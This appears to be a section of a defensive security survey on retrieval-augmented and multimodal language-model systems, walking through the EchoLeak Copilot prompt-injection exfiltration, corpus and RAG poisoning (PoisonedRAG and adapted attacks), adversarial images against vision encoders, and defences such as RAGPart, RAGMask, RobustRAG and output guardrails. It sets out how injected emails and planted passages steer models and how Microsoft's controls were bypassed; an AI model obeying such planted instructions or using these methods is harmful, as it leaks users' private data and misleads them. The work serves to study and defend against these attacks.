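A component's authority is better recorded as a list of what it can read, what it can change and whom it can contact than as a count of its interactions. Gandhi and colleagues estimate the potential impact of compromising an agent from the number of interactions it has with others. That is easy to automate, but it would rank a busy agent that only sorts messages above an isolated one that can make payments.

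A model can also treat some parts of its context as more authoritative than others. *GitInject* (2026) tested two prompt injection attacks, each worded ten ways, against a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an automated workflow. All twenty versions succeeded when placed in a configuration file that the agent treats as instructions, and all twenty failed when placed in the description of a proposed code change. The test covered one workflow with a single run per version, so the result may not hold elsewhere. A rating of "contribute to the context" would have been the same for both places. The help desk's defender should therefore note where in the context each text ends up, since the ticket agent may treat a tool description as more authoritative than a quoted ticket.

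### EchoLeak

We can test the rules on a real vulnerability, though with the benefit of hindsight. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails, files and chats. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft deployed a fix in May, the details became public on 11 June, and there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

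Reddy and Gujral describe an attacker who starts from a weak position: an outsider who cannot query Copilot and has no account at the company, but can send an employee an email. If the employee later asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves the email to help answer it, instructions in the email can cause private data to leave the company without the employee clicking on anything.

The rules give nearly the same chain here as for the attachment. The outsider can make arbitrary changes to their own email and can contribute to the employee's mailbox. When Copilot retrieves the email, the outsider can contribute to Copilot's context and so influence its answer. A defender who applied the rules would have seen that an outsider could affect what Copilot told employees, even though only employees could use it.

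The rules would have missed the theft in EchoLeak. According to the table of implications, someone who contributes to an asset can infer things about their own data only, but the outsider in EchoLeak could obtain anything in Copilot's context. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) lists the chat history, the documents Copilot had fetched, and details such as user and organisation names. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say that attackers can use one capability to obtain another, but none of their three rules covers an attacker who uses the ability to write to gain the ability to read.

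The vulnerability's official records have the same mismatch. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classes the flaw as command injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into a system. But Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces a severity rating of 9.3 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and a low impact on integrity. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) records another Copilot flaw with the same score and the same two impact ratings.

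Ordinary software sent the private data out. The program that displayed Copilot's answer automatically contacted an outside address that contained the data. The list of four transitions covers only those between models and retrieval, so it omits this one. A defender who had asked which components read each output, as the previous section recommended, would have found the display program and could then have checked what it was able to contact.

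Microsoft had several controls along this path. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a browser policy restricted the sites from which the page could load content. The researchers got past all of them. No one could have predicted that from the rules, which describe what an attacker gains if a control fails but not how likely it is to fail or whether Copilot would retrieve the email. In Ravia's account, Copilot retrieved the researchers' test email for questions on various topics.

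Rating Copilot's authority separately would have shown the danger more clearly. Copilot could read whatever the employee could, and its answers went to a program that could contact the internet. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a privileged program to fetch data for it. This is the old confused-deputy flaw, whose name David C borrowed for language models. In a blog post, Willison attributes such attacks to the combination of private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The exposure concerns the attacker's control, while the private data and the way to send it out concern the authority of the system that reads the text. A defender can reduce that authority without having to recognise a malicious email.

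An attack catalogue could also have helped, because a similar flaw was already public. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a vulnerability that a researcher found in the same product in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. As in EchoLeak, an email carried the instructions and Copilot collected private data, but the employee had to click a link to release it. A catalogue entry that listed the click as a requirement would have matched the 2024 flaw and excluded EchoLeak. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues observe that researchers often publish an attack as new when it needs less than its predecessors did. A defender who rules out an attack because of one unmet requirement should therefore also ask whether the attacker could do without that requirement.

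## Embedding models: how they decide or supply what the language model reads

The EchoLeak email could affect Copilot only after Copilot had retrieved it. In most RAG systems, the embedding model's vectors largely determine which passages the search retrieves, but the language model receives only the text of those passages, not the vectors.

In many models that accept images, an embedding model called an image encoder turns the image into vectors, which enter the language model alongside the user's question. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) divides such a model into three parts. The encoder computes vectors for small patches of the image, a projector converts them into the form the language model uses for text, and the language model writes the answer.

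Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list a transition from embedding model to language model, which fits the image case, where the vectors themselves pass to the language model. In text retrieval, the vectors only produce a ranking, and the attacker's capability depends on where their passage ranks. The language model reads the passage only if it ranks high enough. The attacker's exact words then enter the context and may displace a genuine passage, which amounts to withholding that passage for this question.

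When an attacker supplies an image, the system passes the image's vectors straight to the language model, so the image doesn't have to rank high enough to be selected. The attacker can influence those vectors by changing the picture, but cannot set them freely.

### How an added passage displaces a genuine one

For a question vector q and a passage vector p, cosine similarity is

(q · p) / (|q| |p|)

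where q · p, the dot product, multiplies the vectors' matching numbers and adds the results, and |q| and |p| are their lengths. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the ranking works. Suppose an employee at the help desk asks about a printer fault, the question's vector is (4, 3), and the search returns the top two passages.

| Passage | Vector | Dot product with the question | Cosine similarity |
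|---|---|---|---|
| Manual page on the fault | (3, 4) | 24 | 0.96 |
| Older ticket with the fix | (5, 0) | 20 | 0.80 |
| Warranty terms | (0, 5) | 15 | 0.60 |
| Customer's new attachment | (4, 2) | 22 | 0.98 |

Before the customer uploads the attachment, the search returns the manual page and the older ticket. Afterwards, it returns the attachment and the manual page. Nobody has edited or deleted the older ticket, but the language model no longer receives the fix it contains.

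Some systems rank by the dot product alone, which also favors long vectors. If the warranty terms had the vector (0, 10), their cosine similarity would still be 0.60, but their dot product would rise to 30 and put them first. An attacker who can lengthen a passage's vector can therefore make the passage rank higher without making it more relevant.

### Poisoning measured up to the candidate list

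Corpus poisoning means adding passages to a document store so that searches return them. Researchers demonstrated it in 2023 on the embedding models of the time, but many newer embedding models are built on large language models. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested six of these LLM-based models and two older ones, Contriever and BGE-M3, in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*.

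In Li and colleagues' main test, the attacker has a copy of the embedding model's weights and uses it to tune 50 short passages on a set of training questions. Li and colleagues added these passages to collections of millions of documents, then searched with questions not used in the tuning. They counted the attack as successful on a question if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the attack succeeded, averaged over five runs.

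| Embedding model | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Contriever ranks by dot product, and Li and colleagues attribute much of its weakness to passages with inflated vector lengths. They could not explain GTE's perfect record. GTE's developers have not published its training details, and copying one feature of its design into a small Qwen3 model brought no consistent improvement. Larger Qwen3 models were somewhat less vulnerable. On HotpotQA, the attack's success rate fell from 25.1 per cent for the smallest model to 11.0 per cent for the largest.

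The rates also depend heavily on the collection. Linq looks almost immune on MS MARCO, but on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, planted passages reached the list for 44 per cent of questions. A defender therefore can't assume that a published rate applies to their own documents. A search that returns fifty candidates, as the shop's does, also gives planted passages thirty more places, so the rate would be the same or higher. The next section covers whether a planted passage then survives the reranker and changes the answer.

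An attacker may not know which embedding model a system uses. Li and colleagues therefore tested the passages tuned for each model on every other model. The success rate was below 1 per cent for every pair of models on all three collections. Even Contriever almost never returned passages made for another model. They did not test a stronger attacker who first trains an imitation of the target model, which they describe as an open threat.

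The passages in that test were mostly strings of unrelated word fragments in several languages, fitted closely to one model. Readable text transfers to other models much better. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to reword irrelevant documents so that Contriever would return them for a particular question. On Natural Questions, Contriever returned at least one of these documents for 91 per cent of questions, and three other embedding models did so for 70 to 81 per cent. An attacker needs no knowledge of the embedding model to write documents that merely repeat the question, and such documents appeared in the results for 63 to 78 per cent of questions.

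These rates are higher partly because the attacker had an easier task. Li and colleagues' 50 passages had to cover a whole set of unseen questions, while Pathmanathan and colleagues prepared documents for each question in advance. The help desk's customer is closer to the second attacker, because they know which fault they reported and can guess roughly what an employee will ask about it.

A filter for garbled text wouldn't stop readable planted documents either. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher for text that a language model predicts less well. Ordinary documents from Natural Questions scored 143 and the reworded planted documents scored 74, so a perplexity filter would have rated the planted documents more natural than the genuine ones.

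### RAGPart and RAGMask

Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two defences that work during retrieval and don't change the language model. One of them, RAGPart, cuts each document into fragments, computes a vector for each fragment, and averages the vectors in different combinations. For example, averaging five fragments three at a time gives ten averages per document. The system searches each of the ten sets of averages separately and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results. Fragments of a legitimate document tend to have similar vectors, so averaging should change its ranking little. If an attacker has added text to one fragment, averaging it with the others dilutes the effect of that text.

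The protection depends on how many fragments are poisoned. Suppose an average goes wrong only if it includes at least two poisoned fragments. If two of five fragments are poisoned, three of the ten possible three-fragment combinations go wrong, and the genuine documents win the vote. If three are poisoned, seven combinations go wrong, and the genuine documents can lose. Pathmanathan and colleagues also note that majority voting gives its usual guarantee only when the system keeps a single document. In a longer list, a planted document can get enough votes for one of the lower places.

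RAGMask looks for the words that a document's high ranking depends on. It fetches more candidate documents than the system needs, hides a few tokens at a time in each one, and recomputes the document's similarity to the question. If hiding some tokens lowers the similarity by more than a set threshold, RAGMask removes those tokens. It then ranks the trimmed documents again and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

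Both defences worked well in experiments covering four embedding models, two collections and four kinds of planted text. Without a defence, the attacks' success rates ranged from 10 to 95 per cent. RAGPart, with the five-fragment setting above, reduced them to between 0 and 14 per cent, and RAGMask to between 0 and 9 per cent.

The defences also made ordinary searches worse, although Pathmanathan and colleagues describe normal retrieval as preserved. In their detailed results for unpoisoned collections, the share of searches that returned at least one relevant document fell by 22 percentage points with RAGPart and 14 with RAGMask, averaged over the models and collections. For multilingual E5, the best model on Natural Questions, it fell from 94 per cent to 76 with RAGPart and 80 with RAGMask.

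The RAGMask figures for safety and for ordinary use come from different settings, because RAGMask hid ten tokens at a time in the attack tests and one at a time in the tests of normal retrieval. A separate experiment on FiQA, a collection of financial questions, used the same settings for both.

| Setting, hiding ten tokens at a time | Searches returning a relevant document | Searches returning a planted document |
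|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74% | 95% |
| Remove tokens if similarity falls by 0.01 | 66% | 7% |
| Remove tokens if similarity falls by 0.05 | 73% | 28% |
| Remove tokens if similarity falls by 0.1 | 74% | 49% |

A defender therefore has to choose between keeping nearly all genuine results and blocking nearly all planted ones. The two defences also need computing power at different times. RAGPart does most of its computation when a document enters the store, but the system must then keep and search ten vectors per document instead of one. RAGMask runs while the user waits, and with 100 candidates of 200 tokens each, hiding ten tokens at a time means running the embedding model 2,000 times for one question.

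Both defences assume that the attacker has doctored an irrelevant document to look relevant. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither works against a document that is relevant to the question but contains a falsehood, such as a page that places Mount Everest in Spain. An embedding model measures what a text is about and does not measure whether it is true or safe.

The help desk's customer falls into this gap. Their attachment describes the fault the employee is asking about, so it belongs in the results. They also wrote the whole file, so RAGPart has no benign fragments to average with the planted ones. RAGPart and RAGMask are better suited to a marketplace, where a seller might doctor a listing to make it appear in unrelated searches.

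### What stored vectors reveal

Someone who obtains a copy of the document store usually doesn't need to reconstruct the passages from their vectors. The software has to paste passages into the language model's context, so it normally keeps their text next to the vectors or somewhere else it can fetch it. A thief who takes the text along with the vectors can read every passage.

Recovering text from vectors matters when the vectors leak without the text, perhaps from a backup of the search index or from an outside company that hosts it. A thief who has the same embedding model can guess a sentence, compute its vector and look for a match among the leaked vectors, because identical text gives an identical vector, apart from rounding. If only the name varies in a standard letter, for instance, the thief could confirm that it went to a particular customer. Even without an exact guess, the thief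 can learn what the documents are about by comparing their vectors with those of chosen topics.

Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct text from its vector, and short texts are easier to recover than long ones. A thief who does this successfully can read part of the stored passages. How much an attacker could recover depends on the store's embedding model and the length of its passages. Unless a defender has tested how much can be recovered, it is safer to protect the vectors as carefully as the text, and to delete both when a customer asks for their data to be erased.

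Stolen vectors can also help with poisoning. In the printer example, a thief who knew the question could work out that the older ticket scored 0.80 and that any passage scoring higher would displace it. The thief could then check whether an attachment scored above 0.80 before uploading it.

### Images that enter the language model as vectors

Access to the image encoder alone can be enough to disrupt the language model behind it. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered photographs using only the weights of CLIP, whose image encoder many later models reuse. The attack did not use the language model, the user's question or the correct answer, and it changed each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

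They tested three open models that combine CLIP with a language model. The average captioning score fell from 104.8 to 5.8 on CIDEr, which compares a caption with captions written by people. Accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures, fell from 33.3 to 8.1 per cent. Accuracy on a more general set of questions fell proportionally less, from 66.2 to 36.3 per cent. Mei and colleagues found that the models paid more attention to the image when captioning and more to the user's words when answering questions, which may explain why captioning had the largest proportional drop.

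They also give a mathematical reason why the damage gets through the projector. If the projector is a linear map whose smallest singular value is σ, then

change after the projector ≥ σ × change before it

A singular value measures how much the map stretches or shrinks vectors in a given direction. If σ is above zero, the projector cannot cancel the change completely, so the language model receives different vectors. It may still write the same answer, so the experiments are still necessary.

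Making the language model give a description the attacker chose is much harder than making it give a wrong one. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested both on four open models. At least 93 per cent of attempts to make the description wrong succeeded on every model. Attempts to make the model describe an altered photograph as if it were another, randomly chosen photograph succeeded from about 2 per cent of the time for Phi-3.5-Vision to 47 per cent for Granite-Vision. The changes to the photographs were larger than those of Mei and colleagues, at least 12 on the same scale. A small language model judged whether two descriptions matched, so its mistakes affect the success rates.

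A defender should rate the risk of an attacker confusing the model separately from the risk of an attacker steering its description. Confusing the model hides the picture's real content, which may be all an attacker needs to get a banned advert past a screening system. At the help desk, a customer who spoils the description of their own screenshot mostly harms their own ticket. To make the ticket agent take a particular action, they would have to steer the description, which worked much less often.

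### Hardened image encoders

Developers can harden an encoder by training it on altered images. TeCoA, an early method, did this with labelled images. *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced FARE, which needs no labels and trains the encoder to give altered images nearly the same vectors that the original CLIP gives to clean ones. Because the vectors stay close to CLIP's, an operator can swap the new encoder into an existing system without retraining the language model.

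Mei and colleagues tested both hardened encoders inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open image-and-text model. They allowed changes of up to 8 on the 255-point scale, twice the limit used in the encoders' training. The table shows captioning scores, where higher is better.

| Images altered to fool | LLaVA with original CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
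| Original CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 |

FARE scores 13 points lower than the original CLIP on clean images, and images designed to attack CLIP have almost no effect on FARE. When the attacker targets FARE directly, it scores 48.6, far above CLIP's 3.7. But images made to fool TeCoA lower FARE's score to 25.1, so testing an encoder only against attacks designed for it can overstate its robustness.

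Images made to fool hardened encoders also do more damage to models that use other encoders. With a larger allowance of 16, images designed for FARE cut the captioning score of MiniGPT-4, which uses a different encoder, by 91 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for images designed for CLIP. Mei and colleagues suggest that fooling a hardened encoder requires deeper changes to what the image appears to show, and that these changes affect other encoders too. Publishing a hardened encoder can therefore help attackers who don't know which encoder their target uses.

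*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newest method, DAFT. It keeps FARE's comparison with the original encoder and also trains the encoder to match an altered image to its own caption rather than the most similar wrong one. Wang and colleagues report that DAFT performs better under attack than earlier methods in classification, captioning and question answering.

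Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that swapping in an encoder can improve robustness only to a limited extent, because its vectors have to stay compatible with CLIP's. Their objection would also apply to DAFT, which ties the new encoder to the old one. They dropped the compatibility requirement, took encoders trained on altered images at very large scale, and trained the projector and language model to work with them. Under strong attacks, this beat swapped-in encoders by an average of 28 CIDEr points in captioning and 11.7 per cent in question-answering accuracy. Training a standard model on altered images without first replacing its encoder made it worse on both clean and altered images.

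Retraining on that scale is expensive, so Malik and colleagues also tried applying strong random transformations to each image before a standard encoder processed it. This raised scores under attack from near zero to levels comparable with those of hardened models, and scores on clean images dropped only slightly. The attacker in this test knew the model's weights but didn't know the images were being transformed. An attacker who did know could prepare images that still work after the transformations, so the defense may protect less once the method is public.

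## Retrieved documents: from the candidate list to the answer

In the printer example, the customer's attachment reached the top of the search results, but that alone doesn't change the answer. The reranker still has to keep it, and the language model then writes one answer from all the passages in its context.

A planted passage therefore affects the answer only if the system selects it for the context and the model relies on it when writing the answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, named these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Many planted passages meet only one of these conditions.

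### PoisonedRAG

Later work usually starts from PoisonedRAG, an attack published as a preprint in 2024 and at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The attacker can add passages to the document store but can't read the store or query the language model. Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three collections and picked a wrong answer for each question. They planted five passages per question among 2.7 to 8.8 million genuine ones. The language model received the top five search results, and an attack succeeded if the chosen wrong answer appeared in the reply.

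With PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, the attack succeeded on 97 per cent of questions from Natural Questions, 99 per cent from HotpotQA and 91 per cent from MS MARCO. The attacker needed no access to the embedding model for these results. Zou and colleagues also planted other kinds of text, and their results on Natural Questions distinguish between the two conditions.

| Planted text | Share of the five places it filled | Attack success rate |
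|---|---|---|
| The question and nothing else | 100% | 3% |
| Garbled text tuned to the embedding model | 99% | 1% |
| False passages not adapted to the search | 48% | 69% |
| Instructions to give the wrong answer | 73% | 62% |
| PoisonedRAG | 96% | 97% |

The garbled text resembles what Li and colleagues planted in their tests of embedding models. Their text filled nearly every place among the retrieved documents but almost never produced the wrong answer, so a high retrieval rate for such text is weak evidence that an attacker can choose the answer.

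The main test favoured the attacker. The attacker planted five passages and the system retrieved five, so the model often saw no genuine text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted passages outnumber the retrieved passages that contain the correct answer. Zou and colleagues' own results mostly fit this objection. When they varied how many of the five passages were planted, the attack succeeded more often as the number rose, and its success rate became very high once planted passages filled most of the context.

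Retrieving more passages helped only partly. With fifty passages in the context, only about five of them planted, the attack still succeeded on 41 per cent of HotpotQA questions. This doesn't refute the objection, because it may be that few of the other 45 passages contained the answer. To judge how exposed a question is, a defender should count the genuine passages that answer it, since irrelevant ones do little to outweigh a planted passage.

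The attack also worked on more elaborate systems, though less well. It succeeded on 52 to 72 per cent of questions, depending on the collection, against an agent that could search several times before answering. Two RAG designs that assess the retrieved text before using it gave the wrong answer to 70 to 87 per cent of questions. The planted passages were relevant to the questions, so checking for relevance gave no grounds for rejecting them.

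Ordinary monitoring, such as tracking average accuracy on a fixed set of test questions, would probably have missed the attack unless the set included one of the attacker's questions. When Zou and colleagues asked the poisoned system 1,000 other questions, the planted passages changed none of the answers.

### False facts and hidden instructions

A planted passage can contain a false fact, such as the wrong cause for a printer fault, or a hidden instruction, such as a request to put other customers' details in the answer. The false fact can work while the system operates normally, because the developer wants the model to take facts from retrieved documents, whereas the instruction works only if the model treats retrieved text as a command.

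Zou and colleagues' comparison suggests that an attacker who only wants a wrong answer doesn't need an instruction. On HotpotQA, the search returned 99 per cent of both the false passages and the instructions. The false passages succeeded on every question, and the instructions on 93 per cent. These instructions asked only for a wrong answer, but EchoLeak's made Copilot collect private data, which a false statement about a printer could not have done.

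Defences against planted commands may not work against planted false facts, and vice versa. Training a model to ignore commands in retrieved text, as LLMON tries to do, would leave it just as likely to repeat a false fact. A guardrail that checks whether the retrieved passages support the answer would accept a false answer supported by a planted passage. Removing duplicate passages had no effect in Zou and colleagues' tests, because the planted passages were all worded differently. Rewording the user's question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97 to 87 per cent.

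### Chunking and reranking as filters

In their main tests, Zou and colleagues passed the search results straight to the language model. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated PoisonedRAG and two later attacks on a system that also cuts documents into chunks and reranks the results. They then built an attack adapted to that system.

Chunking can separate the part of a planted document that matches the question from the part that misleads the model, or dilute both. To measure the loss, Nie and colleagues define the signal retention rate:

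signal retention rate = (question's similarity to the best-matching chunk) / (question's similarity to the whole document)

If a planted document has a similarity of 0.80 to the question and its best chunk has 0.40, the rate is 0.5. Nie and colleagues put the survival threshold at 0.70, the level at which rerankers reliably kept a chunk in their tests. With chunks of 128 characters, or roughly twenty words, every document from the three earlier attacks had a rate below 0.70. The table gives the median rates at that chunk size and the success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o.

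| Attack | Median signal retention rate | Success with search only | Success with chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 0.319 | 88% | 13% |
| Joint-GCG | 0.297 | 94% | 32% |
| RAG Paradox | 0.343 | 90% | 15% |
| Nie and colleagues' adapted attack | 0.807 | 93% | 92% |

Against the earlier attacks, these filters worked better than many purpose-built defences. They barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack, from 46 per cent with search only to 45 per cent with chunking and reranking.

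Signal retention is probably only part of the explanation. Of the three attacks, Joint-GCG retained the least but succeeded most often. The success rates also seem to have been measured with larger chunks than the retention rates, since the adapted attack succeeded about 92 per cent of the time with 512-character chunks and only 80 to 85 per cent with 128-character ones. At 512 characters, the earlier attacks' median retention was close to 0.70, so many of their documents should have survived chunking. The reranker probably rejected a large share of them for other reasons. Nie and colleagues say that rerankers rank passages higher when they are coherent and answer the question directly, and a passage written to fool an embedding model may not meet those criteria.

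PoisonedRAG's median is also odd. Zou and colleagues aimed for about 30 words of false text in each passage, which 128-character chunks would cut into only two or three pieces, yet the best piece kept less than a third of the similarity. I would be wary of applying the 0.70 threshold to another system without measuring it there.

The same filters had almost no effect on the adapted attack, so the system had weakened the earlier attacks by accident. Late chunking, which computes the chunks' vectors from the whole document before dividing it, helped somewhat, reducing the adapted attack's success rate to between about 70 and 77 per cent with 128-character chunks. Against four published defences, the success rate was 69 to 84 per cent on Natural Questions with GPT-4o.

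A defender who tested such a system only with PoisonedRAG would measure a success rate of 13 per cent and might stop testing. That rate would be little guide to how well an attack designed for chunking and reranking would work. Even PoisonedRAG might later succeed more often, because a team could choose larger chunks to improve its answers and unknowingly remove some of the protection.

At the help desk, a customer's attachment may get past both filters without the customer intending it. An attachment that describes one fault and names one cause in a short paragraph fits into a single chunk and answers the employee's question directly. The reranker would probably keep it, whether or not the named cause is correct.

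### What happens to the answers

In *VerTox*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to write false documents that rank highly. Their attacker can query the system, read the top result and add a document, as anyone can with a web search engine. This attacker is stronger than the help desk's customer in one respect, because the customer can't see search results.

The documents worked against rankers that Huang and colleagues had not used in training. A single planted document from the most successful of their three generators ranked first for 82 to 89 per cent of questions on four systems that search a whole collection, averaged over eight sets of questions. On RankLLaMA, a reranker, the figure was 68 per cent. This agrees with Nie and colleagues' finding that reranking is harder to manipulate, though again it gives only partial protection.

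Huang and colleagues then measured the effect on answers. They gave two open language models 100 questions, with between one and ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and used GPT-5 to judge whether the answers were right. Accuracy rose to 70 per cent as the models received more genuine passages. When the results included planted documents, it stayed near 30 per cent however many passages the models received.

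This fall of 40 percentage points can't be compared directly with Zou and colleagues' success rate, because it counts any wrong answer, whereas PoisonedRAG had to produce a particular one. As with altered images, it is easier for an attacker to make the help desk's answer wrong than to choose what it says. The experiment was also small, used no reranker between search and answer, and tested no defences.

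The failed attacks may be more useful to a defender. Planted documents had more trouble outranking a genuine document that answered the question directly and concisely, because they could hardly match the question better. The help desk could therefore write short, direct entries for its most common faults. This would also improve ordinary answers, but a planted passage could still rank second and enter the context.

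### Answering from each passage separately

In all these systems, the language model reads the planted passage and the genuine ones together, so one passage can affect how the model treats the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, which prevents this. The model answers the question once for each passage, seeing only that passage, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer based on it. The software then combines the answers.

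The simplest way to combine the answers from individual passages is to take a vote. Suppose an employee asks whether a fault code points to the fuser or the toner, and the system retrieves five passages, one of them planted. Three of the four genuine passages lead to the answer "fuser" and one to "toner". The planted passage can contain anything, but it gets only one vote, so in the worst case "fuser" still wins by three votes to two.

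In general, the attacker can't change the result if the leading answer's margin among the genuine passages is larger than the number of planted ones. This holds even if the attacker knows the question, the model and the voting rule, because it depends only on the vote counts, whatever the planted passages say.

| Answers from the genuine passages | Planted passages | Worst result | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
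| 3 fuser, 1 toner | 1 | Fuser wins 3–2 | Yes |
| 2 fuser, 1 toner, 1 no answer | 1 | 2–2 tie | No |
| 3 fuser | 2 | Fuser wins 3–2 | Yes |
| 2 fuser | 3 | Toner wins 3–2 | No |

Most questions don't come with a fixed list of answers, so a simple vote would count "the fuser" and "a worn fuser unit" as different answers. One of two solutions from Xiang and colleagues extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each word once per answer, and asks the model to write a final answer using only the common words. If ten passages all produce answers, the default settings keep only words that appear in at least two of those answers, so a single planted passage can't introduce a word on its own.

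The other solution combines the answers while the model is writing. At each step, the model predicts the next token separately from each passage, and the software adds up the probabilities. A probability can't exceed 1, so one planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the leading token is far enough ahead, one planted passage can't put another token in front of it.

Xiang and colleagues used these limits to calculate, for each test question, the worst answer an attacker could cause. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which even that worst answer is correct. With the Mistral-7B model, ten retrieved passages and one planted passage, certified accuracy was 71 per cent on multiple-choice questions. On short-answer questions from RealtimeQA, a set based on news, it was 38 per cent with keywords. Without an attack, the same system answered 71 per cent of the short-answer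 questions correctly, so its certified accuracy was about half its normal accuracy.

Certified accuracy is a lower limit, so RobustRAG can still answer some of the remaining questions correctly under attack. When Xiang and colleagues tried actual attacks with one planted passage, RobustRAG kept the attacks' success rates at 15 per cent or less. On RealtimeQA with Llama 2, for example, keyword voting cut the success rate of injected instructions from 97 to 12 per cent. The defence made answers take between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long, depending on the method and task.

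### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that the correct answer will appear in the response if the attacker controls no more than a given number of the retrieved passages. It applies only to the questions, passages and model tested. Calculating it requires knowing the correct answer, so a running system can't do this for a new question. Xiang and colleagues tested models from 2023, and anyone using a newer one would have to repeat the tests.

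For short answers, Xiang and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained the reference answer, whatever else it contained. The vote also doesn't undo anything that happens before it. If the model could call tools while reading a single passage, a planted instruction might make it send an email before the software counted any votes. The model should therefore have no access to tools during the separate readings.

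The guarantee depends most of all on the number of planted passages. In the tests, certified accuracy fell as that number rose and reached zero when five of the ten passages were planted. Xiang and colleagues consider a small number realistic for web search, where an attacker would struggle to control most of the top results. A help desk that accepts attachments from anyone offers less protection. A customer can open several tickets, and chunking can split one long attachment into several passages, each with its own vote. Counting one vote per customer instead of one per passage would prevent customers from gaining extra votes this way, as long as each has only one account.

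Voting can also fail when there are too few genuine passages. If only one old ticket contains the fix, a single planted passage can tie the vote. A model that reads both together might detect that one looks suspicious, but a vote gives them equal weight.

Voting fails for a different reason when a question requires several passages. Suppose a manual says that a printer uses fuser model B, and a separate notice says that model B is under recall. An employee who asks whether the printer has a recalled part needs both facts. Neither passage gives the answer when read separately, so there may be no correct votes to count even without an attacker.

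Reading passages in small groups helps a little. In one test, groups of three recovered the seven percentage points of ordinary accuracy that were lost when passages were read separately. But a planted passage can corrupt everything in its group, and ten passages make only four groups, so the attacker needs fewer passages to succeed. The two facts about the fuser would also have to be in the same group. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking such a question into simpler ones and voting on each, but leave this to future work.

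Two newer designs compare vectors instead of counting words. *PRA-RAG* (2026) computes vectors for combinations of passages and chooses a central point close to most of them. It reports success rates for PoisonedRAG as low as 1 per cent, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. *RAGSentinel* (2026) uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, to estimate the direction in which most of them agree. It then gives the language model the passages it keeps all together, which should suit questions like the one about the fuser better than reading each passage separately.

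Both still need most of the passages to be genuine. At the help desk, that is a reasonable assumption for a common fault with dozens of old tickets. But when a new fault appears, the first customer to report it may have written every relevant passage in the store.

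## Guardrails that read a language model's output

If a planted passage changes the answer, the output guardrail is the last component that can block the answer before the help desk's ticket agent acts. The guardrail must decide from text that the customer may have influenced.

### What the guardrail receives

An output guardrail's verdict depends on the query x and the response y:

g(x, y) = 1 if it classes the response as safe, 0 if it classes the response as unsafe

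*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) defines guardrails built on language models this way. An attacker may have shaped either x or y. In a public chatbot, the attacker is often the user, who writes x and influences y through it. At the help desk, an employee writes x, while the customer influences y through the attachment.

The customer has no control over x as long as x contains only the employee's question. But a developer might pass the language model's whole prompt, including retrieved passages, to the guardrail as "the query". This would raise the customer's rating on Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' nine-part scale from influencing the guardrail's input to contributing to it, perhaps without anyone deciding to allow this.

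Text planted by an attacker can help a guardrail judge a model's output, but it can also sway the guardrail's verdict. The developer therefore has to weigh how much each extra piece of text would help the guardrail against the risk that an attacker wrote it.

| The guardrail receives | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| The response only | It has little to read, and the customer can only influence its input | It can miss an answer whose harm depends on the question |
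| The question and the response | It can judge whether the answer fits the question | In a public chatbot, the attacker writes part of its input directly |
| The question, the response and the retrieved passages | It can check whether the passages support the answer | The customer's exact words reach it, and even harmless passages can change its verdict |

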